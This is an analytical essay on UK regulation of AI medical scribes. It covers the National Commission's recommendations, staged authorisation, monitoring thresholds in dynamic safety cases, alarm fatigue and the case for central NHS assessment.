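### The case for regulating throughout a product's life

According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the National Commission found the same weakness in device law: present approaches mostly suit products that change little, which a regulator can judge reliably in one assessment. It recommended continuous monitoring of AI devices in real use instead of a single approval.

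HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure standards of safety and performance, and 65% wanted more done on post-market surveillance. Patient Safety Learning describes a strong consensus that one-off approvals alone are not enough to assess performance and risk.

HTN's *National Commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 34% of respondents wanted significant reform and 35% a complete overhaul. Respondents chose to take part, so these figures do not measure opinion across the NHS. Support for reform also doesn't always mean support for stricter rules. The article quotes a healthcare professional who found the route into the NHS "too restrictive".

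The Commission also drew on workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that participants put accuracy first and considered human oversight a critical condition for using AI. Human oversight is hard to maintain if users check less as they come to trust a product, a risk that also appears in the MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026). Requiring a clinician to review each output would formally meet the participants' condition, but only monitoring can show whether the review still works.

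### Staged authorisation

The Commission's best-known recommendation is that the MHRA authorise new AI models in stages. The press release compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new model would first be used under close supervision and tight limits, and would gain fuller authorisation once there was evidence that it was safe and performed well. The early sites would include healthcare providers that could show they were ready for AI.

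Some evidence comes only from real use. In the Airlock, Tortus AI's checking software removed about 90% of unsupported text from simulated notes but less than two-thirds from real ones. A staged route would let a regulator find such a gap at a few hospitals before the product reached a hundred.

The results from those hospitals may be too favourable, however. A provider that can prove its readiness probably has an innovation team, good microphones and trained staff, and its clinicians know that the product is on trial. An ordinary practice may have none of these. At least one early site should therefore have average equipment and little spare time, with extra supervision to protect its patients.

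It is also unclear whether a product should return to supervision when the manufacturer replaces its foundation model after full authorisation. If it must, manufacturers would put off updates, but otherwise the evidence from the supervised stage may no longer describe the product. A predetermined change control plan could specify which updates return a product to that stage.

Staged authorisation offers little to makers of Class I devices, who already certify their products without outside approval, and nothing to makers of AI scribes that are not medical devices.

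### Class I, shared duties and fines

HTN reports that the Commission was critical of Class I, the lowest class, because manufacturers have self-declared many AI products as Class I, leaving a limited understanding of the risks and benefits to patients. Some of these products may need more than registration before deployment. The Commission also wanted a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that accounts for clinical risk and the device's whole life, while keeping requirements proportionate for low-risk devices.

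A new definition could bring summarising scribes back under device law. That seems unlikely soon, because the MHRA and NHS England said in July that the guidance placing these scribes outside device law reflected the Commission's own recommendation.

The Commission recommended sharing responsibility through contracts in which the manufacturer and the healthcare provider each set out their risk controls and regulatory commitments. It said frontline staff should not be "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities" without support. Health departments would develop a toolbox to help providers judge whether they are ready to deploy a product, and providers would share their risk controls in a common repository. These measures could also help with scribes that are not medical devices, since hospitals are free to use the same contract terms and controls for them.

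A shared repository would save work, particularly for practices without a safety officer. But checking that a control works locally may take days, even if copying it takes minutes. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation (the Commission's research partner), says in the same MHRA press release that the real test is whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

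The Commission also wanted manufacturers to report on performance more regularly, including when a product gets worse, and the public to be able to search safety information on each device. Such a database could easily mislead readers if it listed only error counts. Suppose one company audits 10,000 notes and reports 40 serious errors, while a competitor audits none and passes on two complaints. The more careful company would appear twenty times worse. Each entry therefore needs to include the number of notes checked as well as the number of errors.

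ABHI, a trade association for health technology companies, told the MHRA that the EU and the UK have no effective mechanism for systematically sharing post-market data. British hospitals might therefore be slow to learn of a fault that EU hospitals had already found in the same product.

Stronger enforcement would give manufacturers more reason to meet these duties. According to AJ Bell's *Tougher UK penalties proposed for AI health firms over safety breaches*, the MHRA could fine manufacturers that break legal requirements and put patients at risk. A fine deters a company only if it expects the regulator to discover the breach. For example, if a company sees a 2% chance of a £500,000 fine, its expected cost is £10,000, which may be less than the cost of a year of proper monitoring. ABHI says there has been especially little visible enforcement for self-declared Class I products. More inspections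 might therefore achieve more than larger fines.

HSSIB welcomed the report in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). Its interim chief executive, Dr Rosie Benneyworth, supported shared responsibility and regulation throughout a product's life. She particularly welcomed a recommendation that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors (how people actually work with a product) during design and testing. HSSIB will consider the recommendations as it investigates scribes in hospitals. That investigation could be more useful for scribes that summarise than most of the Commission's proposals, because HSSIB can examine a patient safety problem whether or not the software is a medical device.

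### The government's reply and the third Airlock phase

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, but some of its commitments are firmer than others. According to Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA will publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices by December 2026 and start consulting in 2027 on which products count as devices and which class they belong in. A roadmap with timelines and responsibilities for every recommendation is due by spring 2027. The government has promised only to explore new pathways for staged authorisation.

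The MHRA opened applications for the third phase of the AI Airlock on the same day. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) says this phase will focus on post-market surveillance and on managing AI devices safely throughout their use. Robinson reports that developers, regulators and healthcare partners will work together on it and that the results will shape later MHRA guidance.

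The draft guidance on changes is due before any company could finish a third-phase test, so it has to rely largely on the earlier phases. The most detailed test of changes in those phases, NHS England's work on Safe Summarisation, used synthetic notes and a judge whose scores nobody had matched to clinicians'. The MHRA should therefore leave room to revise the guidance once it has results from live use.

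The third phase could answer some questions that the second left open. A company could have clinicians read a sample of accepted notes while its dashboard recorded edits, to learn whether edits fall because the drafts improve or because clinicians check them less carefully. It could also record how many alerts its monitoring produced, how many were real and how long staff took to investigate each one. The alert figures would help hospitals decide how much monitoring they have the resources to do.

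The MHRA has since announced a separate sandbox for mental health to explore how to evaluate and regulate safety approaches in digital mental health technologies (MHRA, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026).

### Safety cases that live evidence can reopen

Manufacturers and hospitals could make their safety cases more responsive without waiting for new rules. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) sets out the idea with an example from aviation. The safety team identifies where its argument is uncertain, monitors those points, analyses the data and responds by changing the system or the argument. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez, Mathew and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the most capable AI models. It links claims to safety performance indicators, a method from self-driving cars in which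 a measurement outside its limit shows that a claim may no longer hold.

The DCB standards already expect organisations to keep the safety case current, but work on it restarts only after somebody notices a problem. Setting a numerical threshold in advance reduces this reliance on people noticing. The example entry below applies this method to an AI scribe that may leave out a drug allergy.

| Part | Entry |
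| --- | --- |
| Claim | The scribe omits a stated drug allergy from fewer than 1% of the drafts that should include it |
| Evidence at approval | One omission in 600 test consultations in which the patient stated an allergy |
| Assumptions | The model version, prompt and templates have not changed; local patients resemble those in the test |
| Live evidence | Each week, a clinician compares 100 drafts with recordings in which the patient stated an allergy |
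| Threshold for a closer look | Four or more omissions in four weeks: check twice as many drafts |
| Threshold for reopening the claim | Six or more omissions in four weeks, or any change to the model, prompt or templates |
| Response | The safety officer marks the risk rating as provisional, warns users and decides whether to suspend the scribe |
| Closing the claim again | New tests support the 1% limit for the current version |

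The evidence at approval is just strong enough to support the claim. With one failure in 600 tests, the team can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 0.8%.

This claim supports a larger one about the patient's record. If clinicians catch half of the omissions, as they roughly did without help in the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, then a 1% omission rate in drafts leaves 0.5% in the record. On the scale of Asgari and colleagues, that is Very low, which gives a rating of 2 at Major severity. The rating would rise to 3 once 1% of these notes entered the record with the error, which would take a rate of 2% in the drafts:

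$$0.02 \times (1-0.5) = 0.01$$

The limit of 1% therefore leaves a margin, and the reopening threshold has to detect a rise to 2%. Over four weeks, the clinician checks 400 drafts. If the scribe really omits 0.5% of allergies, the expected number of omissions is two, and the chance of finding six or more is

$$1-\sum_{k=0}^{5}\frac{e^{-2}\,2^k}{k!} \approx 0.017$$

A scribe that is working well would trigger the threshold by chance in about 1.7% of four-week periods. If the true rate rose to 2%, the expected number would be eight, and the threshold would catch the change in about 81% of periods. At a true rate of exactly 1%, the threshold would be triggered in only about 21% of periods, so the team should not treat a period without a trigger as proof that the claim still holds.

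The claim has to be reviewed after any change to the model, even if no patient has been harmed, because the 600 tests were run on a different version. That review depends on the supplier telling the hospital about the change. The rate at which clinicians catch omissions also has to be measured in live use. If they caught only 20% instead of half, a scribe still within its 1% limit could leave an error in 0.8% of these notes, and the audit of drafts would show nothing unusual.

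How the team picks the 100 consultations also affects which errors it finds. Searching transcripts for words such as "allergic" takes little effort, but it will miss every case in which the speech software failed to transcribe the word. Choosing patients who already have an allergy on record would find some of those cases, if the doctor discussed the allergy.

A more basic limit of the method is that a team can set thresholds only for hazards it has thought of. An allergy audit would not reveal that a scribe had started attributing relatives' illnesses to patients. The team still needs incident reports, and it needs to read whole notes occasionally without looking for a particular error.

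### Too many alarms

Checking one such claim would cost about £500 a week, or £26,000 a year, at the £5 a note that Asgari and colleagues paid each doctor. The cost may be lower, since checking for a single fact should be quicker than checking a whole note. But a scribe's hazard log could easily contain ten claims that warrant live evidence.

Responding to alarms would also take time. The trusts in the compliance research reported an average of 107 technologies and the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers. If such a trust monitored ten claims for each technology and every product worked well, a false alarm rate of 1.7% would produce about 18 false alarms every four weeks. At half a day each, these would take up nine of the safety officers' roughly 22 working days in that period. The lower threshold, which a healthy claim would cross in about 14% of periods, would add more than a hundred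 requests for a closer look.

Staff who spend that long on false alarms will probably start to dismiss alarms, including real ones, just as clinicians may stop reading drafts that are usually right.

Raising every threshold would reduce the number of alarms but delay the real ones. Monitoring fewer claims would be better. If the trust chose its ten riskiest products and monitored five claims for each, it could expect fewer than one false alarm every four weeks. Ordinary incident reporting would still cover the other products. Tiers in the revised DCB standards would give hospitals a defensible way to choose which products to monitor. This is another reason to assign tiers by potential harm rather than by the supplier's marketing.

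### Assessing each product once for the whole NHS

Oskrochi and colleagues found that NHS organisations held both safety case reports for only 17.3% of deployments. They propose combining central assessment with local risk management. If 50 trusts buy the same scribe, each is currently supposed to examine the supplier's documents. A central body could examine them once and publish the result, leaving each trust to manage the risks specific to its own patients, templates, equipment and staff.

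*Aligning vision and reality*, from Health Innovation Network, an organisation that helps the NHS adopt new technology, calls for national platforms that independently test AI products against benchmark datasets. NHS England's consultation lists certification of products or suppliers as one possible kind of support, and asks how to apply the standards when several organisations deploy similar technology.

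A central body could afford tests that no single trust can. If two doctors each checked 3,000 of a scribe's notes at the same £5 per check, the test would cost £30,000. If they found no failures, that would put the true failure rate below about 0.1%. The same result from 400 notes, which would cost a trust £4,000, would show only that the rate was below about 0.75%.

Language models need repeated tests, which raises the cost. With 30 scribe suppliers and four updates each a year, the body would run 120 tests for £3.6 million. If each test took five days of a safety specialist's time, the work would need 600 days, or nearly three full-time people. If 200 organisations each spent one day on every update to a single scribe, they would use 800 days on that scribe alone, and this would not include repeating any of the supplier's tests. The central arrangement is the better use of scarce staff,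 even if these illustrative figures are wrong by a factor of two.

Pooling would also help identify the cause of an alarm. A rise in omissions at one hospital in 40 is likely to have a local cause, such as a new template or a faulty microphone, whereas the same rise at 30 hospitals in one week probably means the supplier has changed something. No hospital could distinguish these cases from its own chart, but a body that received all 40 charts could do so within days.

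Central assessment also has risks. If the body misses a fault, the mistake affects every trust at once. Suppliers may tune their products to the test recordings, so the body would have to keep the recordings secret and replace them regularly. A busy practice may also treat a central pass as proof that the scribe is safe in its own consulting rooms.

Where the body was legally based would determine which products it covered. The MHRA regards products that are not devices as outside its remit, so an assessment that included summarising scribes would need to be run within the NHS. The national registry is an obvious starting point because it already collects documents from scribe suppliers, though it currently checks only that the documents are complete. Hospitals and practices would remain responsible under DCB0160 for how they use the product. A central assessment in England would not automatically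 apply in Scotland or Wales, but health boards there could presumably use its published results.

### Would continuous assurance slow useful tools?

Industry accepts monitoring in principle but objects to applying the same requirements at every level of risk. techUK told the MHRA that surveillance should account for changes in performance over time, with more continuous oversight for higher-risk uses and no disproportionate obligations for lower-risk tools. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Research Engagement Report* records similar concerns that over-regulation could slow access to beneficial technology and overburden developers and healthcare providers.

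The objection has some force. Patients miss out on benefits when a good tool arrives late. In the London scribe trial, for example, appointments were 8.2% shorter with the scribe. Fixed costs also fall hardest on small companies. An allergy audit that costs £26,000 a year works out at £260 per customer for a supplier with 100 hospitals and £13,000 for one with two. Shared audits and public funding for central tests would both reduce this disadvantage.

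Manufacturers can monitor a product without delaying its release. Showing that serious errors occur in fewer than one note in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tests without a serious error, and few companies will pay for that many. A staged release would let a manufacturer collect part of this evidence while the AI scribe is already saving time. Patients at the early sites would bear more of the risk, so those sites would need to review each note more closely than hospitals that join later.

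Regulators and hospitals risk accepting weaker evidence at the start in return for monitoring that then does not happen. Many NHS organisations cannot produce the safety documents they are already supposed to hold, so a promise of weekly audits deserves some scepticism. Making early access conditional on the monitoring would be safer. The hospital would name the people who will read the notes, the supplier would agree to keep the transcripts they need, and the scribe would be switched off if the audits stopped.
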